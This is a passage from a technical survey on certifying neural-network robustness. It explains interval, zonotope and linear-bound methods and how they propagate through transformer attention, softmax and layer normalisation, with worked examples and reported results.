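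In *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023) report that, for a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons each, IBP takes computation on the order of $Ln^2$ and zonotopes on the order of $L^2n^3$. Zonotopes have an extra factor of $n$ because each layer can add on the order of $n$ generators, and an extra factor of $L$ because generators accumulate across layers.

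The actual running time depends on the region, because a larger region makes more neurons unstable. Singh and colleagues ran DeepZ on a digit classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons. The average time rose from 5 seconds at $\epsilon = 0.1$ to 7 seconds at 0.2 and 17 seconds at 0.3, while the share of regions it certified fell from 97% to 79% and then 37%.

Transformers add generators in other places too, because attention multiplies varying quantities and needs propagation rules of its own.

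### Order reduction

A verifier can limit the growth in the number of generators by replacing a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff) defines a zonotope's order as its number of generators divided by its number of dimensions. For example, a zonotope of order 5 in 100 dimensions has 500 generators.

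The standard method for reducing the number of generators comes from a 2005 paper by Antoine Girard on predicting the behaviour of physical systems. As *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) describes it, the method reaches order $\rho$ in $n$ dimensions by keeping $(\rho - 1)n$ generators and enclosing the rest in a box. The box's radius in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the discarded generators' entries in that coordinate. The box adds at most $n$ generators, one per coordinate.

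Suppose a zonotope in two dimensions has the generators (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, 0), (0.1, 0.2) and (0, 0.3), and the target is order 2. The method keeps two of them, say the first two, and replaces the other three with a box with radii 0.6 and 0.5, which adds the generators (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.5). The limits of each coordinate stay the same, but if the next layer computes $x_1 - x_2$, the radius is 3.1 instead of 2.9. The radius grows because the box treats the entries 0.1 and 0.2 as independent, although they came from the same generator and would have partly cancelled.

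The choice of generators to keep therefore matters. Kopetzki and colleagues describe a rule that scores each generator by the sum of its entries' absolute values minus the largest of those values, then puts the lowest-scoring generators in the box. A generator that changes only one coordinate scores 0, and putting it in the box loses nothing. In the example, the first two generators score 1 each and the others score 0.1 or less.

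At order 1, the method keeps no generators and replaces the whole zonotope with a box. Doing this after every affine layer gives the same boxes as IBP and the same wrapping effect. The order therefore controls how close the method is to IBP or to full zonotope propagation, although a reduced zonotope still uses a sloped band at each unstable ReLU.

*RAZeR* also describes a way to remove generators without a box. The verifier chooses $n$ generators as a basis, writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, and lengthens the basis generators enough to cover it. This works well when the surplus generators point in similar directions to the basis generators, and badly when the basis generators are nearly parallel. Krsmanović and colleagues choose between the box and the basis for each generator by estimating how much width each would add after the next linear map. On eleven simulations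 of physical systems, this gave tighter sets than any single method in almost every case, and took about 10% longer on average. They suggest using the method for neural networks but did not test it on them. It may suit networks well because the next layer's weights are known in advance.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) illustrates how much precision Girard's method can lose. In its experiment, an eight-layer network predicted the behaviour of a system of tanks and a pendulum step by step, with each output set used as the next input set. After 20 steps, zonotopes of order 200 were about a tenth the size of those of order 20. Raising the order from 100 to 200 made little difference, probably because the remaining imprecision came from the activation functions.

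High orders are less practical for embeddings than for a pendulum. For the ten-token sentence in BERT-tiny, a zonotope of order 20 has 25,600 generators with 1,280 entries each, or about 33 million numbers at each layer. Order 100 would require five times as many.

### Backward linear bounds

Two other widely used methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, enclose each activation function between an upper and a lower line that need not be parallel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly's upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and its lower line is either $y = 0$ or $y = x$, whichever encloses less area. To find a neuron's upper limit, the verifier starts with the neuron's formula in terms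 of the previous layer. It replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative one by its lower line, then repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In the worked example, each hidden neuron is at most half its input plus 1, so $y \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 2 = x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3. Both lower lines are 0, so $y$ is at least 0, and DeepPoly gets the range of 0 to 3 without help from IBP.

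Müller and colleagues say these methods need the same order of computation as zonotopes, $L^2n^3$, and are typically more precise. They need this much computation because the lines at each ReLU depend on its input limits, so the verifier has to trace the formulas back to the network's input for every layer. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per neuron because keeping both would double the number of possible formulas with each substitution. This can make it less precise than a zonotope. For example, when $x$ is between −2 and 2, the true range of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac12x$ is 0 to 1. The zonotope formula reduces to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_{\text{new}}$, which gives exactly that range, while DeepPoly's lower line of 0 gives −1 to 1. A lower line with slope ½ would also give the exact range. Any slope from 0 to 1 is sound, and some later verifiers use gradients to search for the best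 one.

### Hybrid and constrained zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope is the sum of a zonotope and a box. Each new ReLU error affects only one neuron at first, so the verifier can store all of a layer's errors as a single vector of radii instead of adding a column to $G$ for each. The saving lasts until the next affine layer, where the errors spread to other neurons and must become ordinary generators if the verifier is to keep track of them. Müller and colleagues combine this idea with regular order reduction, which keeps $G$ square and lowers the cost to the order of $Ln^3$. (Some papers use the name "hybrid zonotope" for a different object, in which some factors can only be −1 or 1. These can represent a ReLU network exactly, but Koller and colleagues note that they do not scale to large networks.)

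A constrained zonotope adds linear conditions on the factors. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) adds two conditions for each unstable ReLU, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$. These cut off the parts of the band that lie below ReLU's graph, including all the negative outputs. In the worked example, they raise the lower limit of $y$ from −1 to 0 and leave the upper limit at 3.

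Setting every factor to 1 or −1 may break a condition, so the verifier can no longer compute the limits as simple row sums and has to solve a linear program for each one. Debbas and colleagues tested both kinds of zonotope on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, to bound the error caused by storing a network's numbers with fewer bits. Plain zonotopes were on average about 300 times faster than an existing method based on polyhedra. At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes took 65–80% less time than the existing method and gave error bounds 70–85% narrower. At larger radii, the existing method gave tighter bounds.

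Conditions on the factors can also narrow down where a violation might be. Suppose the goal in the worked example is to prove that $y$ never exceeds 2.5. The zonotope gives $y = 1 + \beta_1 + \tfrac12\beta_3 + \tfrac12\beta_4$, and the last two terms add at most 1. A violation therefore requires $\beta_1 > 0.5$, and since $\beta_1$ is $x_1$, three quarters of the input region is already safe. On the remaining quarter, each hidden neuron's input ranges from −0.5 to 2, and a second zonotope gives an upper limit of 2.4, which completes the proof.

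Koller and colleagues built a verifier that combines this kind of refinement with branch and bound. It uses only matrix operations, which run efficiently on GPUs, instead of solving linear programs. On a set of sentence-classification problems from a 2024 verification competition, refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from about 4,400 to 1,530 among problems the verifier could solve both with and without refinement. It also raised the share of problems solved, by either a proof or a counterexample, from 80.8% to 89.2%. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which uses backward linear bounds, solved all of them in the competition.

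## How bounds pass through attention, softmax and layer normalisation

A transformer block first uses attention to mix information between tokens, then applies a feed-forward network to each token separately. The feed-forward network consists of affine layers and activations, so the earlier rules cover it. Attention and layer normalisation need new rules because they multiply uncertain quantities together and divide one by another.

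Affine maps turn each token's embedding into three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For token $i$, an attention head computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{a_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j s_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The score $a_{ij}$ is high when query $i$ matches key $j$. Softmax, the middle formula, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The block adds this output, after another affine map, to the token's embedding and normalises the result. (Some models, such as GPT-2, normalise before attention instead.)

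### Multiplying queries by keys

A dot product is a sum of products, so a verifier can bound each product separately. If $q$ lies between $l_q$ and $u_q$, and $k$ between $l_k$ and $u_k$, the interval rule uses the smallest and largest of the four corner products $l_ql_k$, $l_qu_k$, $u_ql_k$ and $u_qu_k$ as the bounds. This range is exact if $q$ and $k$ vary independently. In attention they often don't, because one change to the input can change both.

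A zonotope verifier writes both numbers as formulas in the same factors, $q = c_q + g_q\cdot\beta$ and $k = c_k + g_k\cdot\beta$. Multiplying them gives

$$qk = c_qc_k + (c_q g_k + c_k g_q)\cdot\beta + (g_q\cdot\beta)(g_k\cdot\beta).$$

The first two terms already have the form of a zonotope. The last is quadratic, so the verifier replaces it with a new generator that covers its range. If $r_q$ and $r_k$ are the radii of $q$ and $k$, the quadratic term lies between $-r_qr_k$ and $r_qr_k$. The verifier can narrow this range a little because the square of a factor lies between 0 and 1. It can also add up the quadratic terms of a dot product, so that each score needs only one new generator.

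A polynomial zonotope avoids the approximation by giving products of factors, such as $\beta_1\beta_2$ or $\beta_1^2$, their own generators, so the product of two affine formulas is exact.

The methods differ when a later step compares two scores. Suppose a query $q = 2 + \beta$ and two keys, $k_1 = 1 - \beta$ and $k_2 = -\beta$, all depend on one input factor $\beta$. With one-dimensional vectors, the scores are $a_1 = 2 - \beta - \beta^2$ and $a_2 = -2\beta - \beta^2$.

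| Quantity | Intervals | Zonotope | Polynomial zonotope | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 to 6 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2.25 |
| $a_2$ | −3 to 3 | −3 to 2 | −3 to 2 | −3 to 1 |
| $a_1 - a_2$ | −3 to 9 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The zonotope replaces $-\beta^2$ with $-\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_{\text{new}}$ in each score. The two scores get different new factors, so the remainders add up in the difference instead of cancelling. The polynomial zonotope keeps $\beta^2$ in both formulas, and the difference is exactly $2 + \beta$. (A zonotope verifier could get the same result here by subtracting the keys before multiplying, since $k_1 - k_2$ is always 1.)

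Zonotopes lose their advantage if the verifier doesn't track which factors the query and key share. Winninger, Urban and Wei's *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* gives a dot-product rule that keeps the factors of the two vectors separate. Keeping them separate gives $a_1$ a range of −2 to 6, which is wider than the interval rule's 0 to 6.

An exact formula still leaves the problem of finding its limits. Zhang and colleagues bound a quadratic formula $c + a\cdot\beta + \beta^{\top}H\beta$, with $H$ symmetric, from above by

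$$c + \sum_k |a_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + 2\sum_{k<l} |H_{kl}|.$$

This takes the largest value of each term separately, which is why the table gives 3 instead of 2.25 as the upper limit of $a_1$. It loosened the bounds only a little in their experiments on small transformers. For differences between first-layer scores, the bound was within 0.5% of the largest value that a strong attack could reach.

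The number of terms is a bigger obstacle. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, a query depends on 128 factors and another token's key depends on 128 others, so a single score can contain 16,384 products. Zhang and colleagues use order reduction. They report that keeping the 16 products with the largest generators is enough for near-exact results when combined with the constraints on softmax and layer normalisation described below.

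### From scores to attention weights

A token's attention weight rises with its own score and falls when any other score rises. If the verifier has only an interval for each score, the lowest possible weight for token $j$ therefore combines its own lowest score with everyone else's highest, and the highest possible weight does the opposite:

$$\underline{s}_j = \frac{e^{l_j}}{e^{l_j} + \sum_{m\ne j} e^{u_m}}, \qquad \overline{s}_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j} + \sum_{m\ne j} e^{l_m}}.$$

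No method can improve these limits from the intervals alone, since a combination of scores inside the box reaches each of them. Better limits require information about how the scores vary together. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{a_j}$ gives

$$s_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{m \ne j} e^{a_m - a_j}},$$

so the weight depends only on differences between scores. In the example above, the separate score intervals put the first token's weight anywhere from 0.05 to 0.9999. The zonotope's range for the difference gives 0.50 to 0.98, and the polynomial zonotope's gives the true range, 0.73 to 0.95.

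To track dependencies past softmax, a verifier needs a formula for each attention weight as well as its limits. Early work, including that of Shi and colleagues, split softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and approximated each step. The zonotope rule for the exponential encloses the curve between two parallel lines, as for ReLU. The area between them is smallest when the upper line joins the curve's ends and the lower line is tangent to the curve.

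The smallest area isn't always the best choice, because it can give the exponential a negative lower limit even though an exponential is always positive. For an input between −1 and 1, the lower limit is −0.19. A negative limit can make the next step impossible, because the reciprocal has no finite bounds on an interval that contains zero. Winninger and colleagues therefore also require the lower line to touch the curve at most 1 above the input's lower limit. In this case it touches at 0, and the formula becomes $1.36 + x + 0.36\beta_{\text{new}}$, which ranges from 0 to 2.72. Using score differences also helps, because the 1 in the denominator keeps the sum away from zero.

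All these rules bound each weight separately and so ignore the fact that the weights sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three tokens whose weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. These limits alone allow the first two tokens to both have a weight of 0.5, so a verifier that uses only the limits cannot prove that the first gets more attention. But the three lower limits sum to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token's weight exceeds the second's by 0.2.

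The constraint that the weights sum to 1 also helps when the weights can still vary. Suppose their limits are [0.4, 0.6], [0.3, 0.42] and [0.05, 0.1]. To find the second token's best case, the verifier starts every weight at its lower limit, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. The second token's weight can rise by 0.12 and the third's by 0.05. The remaining 0.08 has to go to the first token, so its weight is 0.48, still above the second's 0.42.

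For ranking tokens, though, a verifier can skip softmax, since the token with the highest score always has the highest weight. Zhang and colleagues do this by checking the sign of the score difference. If two tokens' score intervals overlap, the constraint that all weights sum to 1 cannot show which token ranks higher, because some scores in the box give the two tokens equal weights and still satisfy that constraint.

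The constraint is more useful for the weighted average that follows. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.73 to 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.27, and some coordinate of both value vectors is exactly 10. The average must be 10, but treating the weights as independent gives bounds of 7.8 and 12.2. To use the constraint, the verifier again starts with each weight at its lower limit, then gives the remaining weight first to the tokens with the smallest values for the lower bound, and to those with the largest for the upper bound. This only requires sorting the values, so it takes little computation.

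### Dividing by an uncertain scale

Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector so that its coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ coordinates,

$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad y_k = w_k z_k + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are learned constants. Subtracting the mean is an affine operation, which zonotopes handle exactly. The division is harder because $\sigma$ depends on the same coordinates as the numerator.

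A vector with two coordinates shows how much precision the division can lose. Let $x_1$ lie between 3 and 5, and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. Both $x_1 - \mu$ and $\sigma$ equal half the difference between the coordinates, so $z_1$ is always exactly 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and the denominator separately. Each ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, which puts $z_1$ between 0.2 and 5. If the intervals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were wide enough to overlap, the lower limit of $\sigma$ would be 0 and the quotient would have no upper limit at all. (Real implementations add a small constant to the variance, but the bound can still become enormous.)

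Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the division by $\sigma$, which leaves an affine layer, and retraining the model. Accuracy hardly changed on either of their two sentiment datasets, Yelp (restaurant and business reviews) and SST (film reviews). Certified radii became much larger. With the standard layer, the average certified $\ell_2$ radius in their comparison was between 0.002 and 0.019, while their upper limits on the true radius were around 15.

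Liu and colleagues also leave the variance out of layer normalisation in their standard transformers, so their radii apply to networks that are easier to verify than the usual kind.

A verifier that keeps the division can use a fact about normalised vectors: no coordinate can be larger than $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value. The coordinates of $z$ sum to 0 and their squares sum to $d$. If one coordinate equals $z_k$, the other $d-1$ must sum to $-z_k$, and their squares total at least $z_k^2/(d-1)$, the value when they are all equal. Therefore

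$$z_k^2 + \frac{z_k^2}{d-1} \le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |z_k| \le \sqrt{d-1}.$$

In the two-coordinate example, this lowers the upper limit from 5 to the correct value of 1. The bound holds however large the input region is and however much error earlier layers have added, so it stops errors from growing indefinitely. But it is loose in wide networks. For BERT-tiny the limit is about 11.3, while a typical normalised coordinate is around 1. The box also includes points where all 128 coordinates reach the limit together, although only one can be that large at a time.

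### DeepT

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, the first major zonotope verifier for transformers, which has rules for both the dot product and softmax. The paper also introduced the multi-norm zonotope, which represents $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls of inputs as well as boxes.

An ordinary zonotope cannot represent a round ball exactly, because its factors vary independently. A multi-norm zonotope adds a second group of factors, $\phi$, which share a limit on their combined size:

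$$x = c + A\phi + G\beta, \qquad \lVert\phi\rVert_p \le 1, \quad \beta_j \in [-1, 1].$$

For an $\ell_2$ ball, the second group adds the Euclidean length of the row of $A$ to a coordinate's radius, instead of the sum of the absolute values of the row's entries. This makes the radius much smaller in high dimensions. For example, if a 128-dimensional embedding can move anywhere in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, the sum of its coordinates can change by at most $11.3\epsilon$. Enclosing the ball in a box would allow a change of $128\epsilon$.

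Bonaert and colleagues reported average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the previous best verifier, which used linear relaxations rather than IBP. They were also the first to certify transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences in which every word could change. Checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer.

The factor of 28 depends on the baseline. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT is notably more efficient than Shi and colleagues' backward method but does not give better verification results. The factor of 28 probably refers to CROWN-BaF, Shi and colleagues' variant that mixes backward and forward propagation to save time. If so, DeepT's main advance over the slower backward method was speed.

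### Better planes for products

Backward verifiers enclose each product $xy$ between two planes. For $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, the product $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives a lower plane, and the opposite corner gives another:

$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y.$$

Two upper planes follow in the same way. Shi and colleagues used the first lower plane and one of the upper planes everywhere. They had shown that these planes have the smallest possible average gap to $xy$ over the rectangle, and that the other lower and upper planes do equally well.

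Huang and colleagues point out that every weighted average of the two lower planes is also sound and has the same average gap. The average gap therefore cannot decide which plane to use. What matters for a proof is the gap near the input where the network's margin is smallest, and this differs from one query to the next. Their verifier gives each product its own mixing parameters and uses gradient descent to find the values that raise the final margin most. (An equal mix of the planes gives the zonotope rule with a remainder of $\pm r_xr_y$, so that rule is one fixed choice from this family.)

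In tests on transformers with one to three layers, with one token changed at a time, the method raised the average certified radius by 0.3% to 10%, depending on the dataset, depth and norm. The gains were smallest for the one-layer SST model, where the optimisation often gave a worse result than the fixed planes. For a three-layer network, checking one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the baseline.

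A second version of their method starts from curved bounds. Their average gap is one third smaller than that of the planes, and any plane that touches one of them is a valid linear bound. This version certified smaller average radii than the mixing method in every setting, and sometimes smaller than the baseline.

Liu and colleagues arrived at the same family of mixed planes from a different direction. The tighter of two upper planes $U_1$ and $U_2$ at each point is

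$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

Choosing the plane then reduces to choosing a lower line for a ReLU. A line with slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives the plane $(1-\alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_2$.

They propose a quick rule, DeepPoly's choice between slopes 0 and 1 by area, and a slow gradient search for the best slope. Under their formulas, however, the ReLU's input always ranges from $-w$ to $w$, where $w$ is the product of the two intervals' widths, so the areas are equal and the quick rule can't distinguish between the slopes. Its measured gains may therefore come from how the program breaks ties or from using the second pair of planes at all.

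The benefit grew with depth. With one layer, both versions performed about as well as the baseline, CROWN-BaF. With six, the quick rule certified radii up to 1.8 times larger, and the search up to 3.6 times larger. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, the radii were up to about 2.7 times larger. These gains are the best individual cases, whereas Huang and colleagues' percentages are averages over shallower networks, measured against a different baseline.

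With the search, finding the largest certifiable radius on the six-layer SST network took 974 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for the baseline and 13 for the quick rule.

### The exact optimum over a box of scores

Better planes give tighter bounds on the attention scores, but a verifier still has to propagate those bounds through softmax. *GaLileo* (2024) replaced the usual series of separate approximations with a single linear relaxation of the whole softmax function. This gave certified radii up to 3.24 times larger than CROWN-BaF's in similar running times.

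Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, avoid relaxing softmax at all for one common subproblem. When a backward verifier reaches an attention step, it often has an interval for each score and a fixed number $c_j$ that describes how each token's weight affects the final margin. It then needs the smallest possible value of $\sum_j c_j s_j$. With $y_j = e^{a_j}$, this is the weighted average

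$$\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

Increasing one score $y_j$ while the others stay fixed always pulls the average towards $c_j$, so the average is smallest at one end of $y_j$'s interval. The minimum over all scores therefore lies at one of the $2^K$ corners of the score box, where $K$ is the number of tokens. At the minimum, tokens with $c_j$ below the average must have their highest scores, and tokens with $c_j$ above it must have their lowest. The verifier can sort the tokens by $c_j$ and try each cut-off between the two groups, which leaves only $K + 1$ candidates.

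For example, suppose three tokens have coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and each $y_j$ lies between 1 and 2. The four candidates give averages of 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.75. Each weight on its own can range from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Separate limits on each weight | 0.60 |
| Separate limits, and weights sum to 1 | 0.70 |
| Vertex-Softmax | 0.75 |

The sum constraint still allows the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but no scores in the box produce them, because the first weight would be 2.5 times the third and that ratio cannot exceed 2.

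Some scores in the box attain the minimum, so no sound method can give a tighter bound from the coefficients and score intervals alone. A tighter bound requires information that the intervals discard, such as how the scores vary with each other or with the values.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small attention networks that classify images. For a network that divides each image into 16 patches and distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the method raised the certified rate at $\epsilon = 0.03$ from 20.3% with standard CROWN to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the rate at $\epsilon = 0.02$ rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. On clothing images, with a complete attention and feed-forward block, taking the better of the new bound and CROWN's raised the rate from 5.6% to 14.0%.

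In experiments on artificial attention problems, the method certified 18% of cases with four tokens and none with 32 or more. At 128 tokens, the bound on the margin averaged −0.53, while the worst margin that attacks could find averaged about 0.01. The gap came from bounding the scores by independent intervals (the score box) and bounding the values separately. Softmax added nothing further, because the method solves that step exactly over the score box.

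### Constrained polynomial zonotopes

Zhang and colleagues keep more of the information that score boxes lose by using polynomial zonotopes with equations on the factors. These equations can express that attention weights sum to 1. Affine maps, additions and multiplications change the generators but not the factors, so an equation introduced in one layer remains valid in later ones.

They measured the effect of the constraints on a two-layer transformer with eight coordinates per token. The table gives the average width of the output bounds.

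| Method | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.02$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 63.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| Polynomial zonotope, no constraints | 1.10 | 11.5 | 196.7 | 4,481 |
| With layer normalisation constraint | 1.10 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| With softmax constraint | 0.70 | 3.6 | 32.2 | 656 |
| With both | 0.70 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

Without constraints, the polynomial zonotope is 58 times tighter than IBP at the smallest radius and 58 times looser at the largest. Its approximations of softmax and layer normalisation are accurate close to the original input, but their errors grow quickly with distance and feed into the next layer's products. The softmax constraint helps most at small radii. At large radii, most of the tightening comes from the limit of $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is why the width hardly changes between $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $0.1$. Adding a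 constraint doesn't always help. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, the softmax constraint alone gave tighter bounds than both constraints together.

Even with the constraints, passing sets through one layer after another failed in deeper networks. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to try to prove which token received the most attention in a four-layer test network at $\epsilon = 0.005$. It succeeded for 12.5% of queries in the third layer and none in the fourth, although attacks failed to change the answer for 95% of queries in the third layer and 80% in the fourth.

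They therefore replace all the layers before the one of interest with a single linear formula, so generators no longer accumulate from layer to layer. The generators come from the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's derivatives at the original input, and a remainder covers the difference between the linear formula and the real network. With this method, the proportions rose to 95% and 85%.

The fourth-layer figure is higher than the 80% that survived the attacks, which should be impossible if both figures are for the same queries and every certificate is true. The remainder is a likely source of error, because Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the derivatives at 30 sampled points, which can miss the point where the difference is greatest. They multiply the estimate by a safety factor, but in an earlier version of their GPT-2 experiments, a factor of 1.5 on a similar estimate produced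 two certificates that an attack then disproved. After they raised the factor to 2, attacks found no false certificate in 450 checks of the final outputs of BERT-tiny and GPT-2.

They also derive a remainder that needs no sampling, but on the four-layer network it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate. Their later-layer and output results for BERT-tiny and GPT-2 use the sampled estimate, so these results are not strict proofs. The first-layer certificates don't need this remainder and rest entirely on proved bounds.

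## Why loose bounds stop proving anything in wide and deep networks

In the worked example with two hidden neurons, IBP's range was twice as wide as the true range. With hundreds of neurons per layer, the same kind of error can make IBP's range hundreds of times wider than the true range, and each further layer multiplies the excess.

### How looseness grows with width and depth

A simple example is a network of linear layers, each with a $d \times d$ weight matrix and no activation. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, which keeps the length of a typical vector about the same from layer to layer. Each input coordinate may move by up to $\epsilon$.

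A weight then has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, so the absolute values in a row add up to about

$$s = \sqrt{2d/\pi}.$$

For $d = 768$, the width of the language model BERT-base, $s$ is about 22. After one layer, IBP's bounds are exact, and each coordinate's interval has a radius of about $22\epsilon$.

At the second layer, IBP multiplies the radius by $s$ again, which gives about $490\epsilon$. The true radius depends on $|W_2W_1|$. Each entry of $W_2W_1$ is a sum of $d$ terms with random signs, which largely cancel, so its variance is $1/d$, the same as for a single layer. The absolute values in each row therefore still add up to about $s$, and the true radius stays at about $22\epsilon$. After $L$ layers, IBP's bound is too wide by a factor of about $s^{L-1}$, which is 22 for two layers and 490 for three.

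| Width $d$ | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (BERT-tiny) | 9 | 81 | 740 |
| 768 (BERT-base) | 22 | 490 | 11,000 |
| 4,096 | 51 | 2,600 | 130,000 |

A zonotope verifier multiplies the matrices before it takes absolute values, so its looseness is 1 throughout the table.

A hidden coordinate reaches $22\epsilon$ only at the corner of the input box where every input coordinate moves in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. At that corner, the other 767 hidden coordinates are typically only about $\epsilon$ in size, because the signs of their weights don't match those directions. IBP's box includes points where all 768 reach $22\epsilon$ together, and the second layer adds them up.

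Mao and colleagues prove a precise version of the two-layer result. They measure tightness, the true radius divided by IBP's radius, which is the reciprocal of looseness. With 500 hidden neurons and Gaussian weights, the ratio of the expected radii is 0.056, a looseness of about 18. For deeper linear networks, they prove that tightness falls exponentially with depth. The variance of the weights does not affect tightness, because smaller weights shrink both radii by the same factor.

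ReLUs reduce the looseness a little. About half the hidden neurons in a random network are off for a given input, so only the rest contribute effects that IBP fails to cancel. Mao and colleagues prove that this lowers the looseness of a two-layer network by a factor of $\sqrt2$, for example from 22 to 16 at width 768. Their proof holds in the limit of large width and for regions so small that no neuron switches on or off.

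Trained weights are not random, so these figures do not predict how loose the bounds will be for a particular trained network. Mao and colleagues therefore measured the tightness of IBP bounds on a four-layer image classifier after several kinds of training. Training on adversarial attacks of size 2/255 gave a tightness of 0.001, meaning the bounds were about 1,000 times too wide. With attacks of size 8/255, they were about 140 times too wide. Tightness came close to 1 only when the training used IBP bounds, as in plain IBP training (0.98 at size 8/255) and SABR (0.95), which propagates smaller boxes. Both methods reduce accuracy. These measurements also apply to very small regions.

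Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exact IBP bounds by chance. For two linear layers, IBP is exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output push that output in the same direction. At width 768, if no weight is zero, this condition leaves only 1,535 of the combined matrix's 589,824 signs free and determines the rest.

Narrow layers also reduce precision. Mao and colleagues analyse a random projection that compresses a vector to $k$ numbers and expands it back to its original length. The projection never makes a vector longer, but when the original vector has many coordinates, the tightest box around the outputs has about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$ times the input's radius, and IBP's box has about $2k/\pi$ times. For $k = 64$, these factors are about 6 and 41. Each attention head in BERT-base similarly compresses 768 numbers to 64 and expands them back, though with trained weights.

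### A shrinking state inside a growing box

The wrapping effect can make IBP's bounds grow without limit even in two dimensions. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with a recurrent network, which updates a state $h$ at every token:

$$h_t = 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 \\ 1/2 \end{pmatrix} x_t, \qquad |x_t| \le \epsilon, \quad h_0 = 0.$$

At each step, the matrix turns the state by 45 degrees and shortens it by about 15%. Each input adds a vector of length at most $0.71\epsilon$, which then shrinks by the same 15% at every later step. The state's length therefore never exceeds $0.71\epsilon / 0.15$, or about $4.7\epsilon$.

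IBP removes the minus sign, so every row of the matrix adds up to 1.2. The box's radius follows the rule $r_t = 1.2\,r_{t-1} + \epsilon/2$, which gives

$$r_t = 2.5\,\epsilon\,(1.2^t - 1).$$

| Steps | True radius of the first coordinate | IBP radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5\epsilon$ | $0.5\epsilon$ |
| 5 | $1.7\epsilon$ | $3.7\epsilon$ |
| 10 | $2.5\epsilon$ | $13\epsilon$ |
| 20 | $2.9\epsilon$ | $93\epsilon$ |
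| 50 | $3.0\epsilon$ | $22{,}700\epsilon$ |

A zonotope stays exact because every $x_t$ keeps its own factor, but it gains a generator at each step. A disk also works well because it remains a disk when rotated, and its radius stays below $4.7\epsilon$. Boxes lose no precision over time if the matrix is diagonal or has no negative entries. A shape's precision thus depends on the operations the network applies to it.

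Shrinking the input region doesn't always help for long. Xie and Alanwar construct a small LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, whose true states stay within a range proportional to $\epsilon$. But for every positive $\epsilon$, IBP's box widens to at least 0.94, almost half of an LSTM's full output range of −1 to 1. Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller only delays this by a roughly constant number of steps.

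### From a wide bound to a failed certificate

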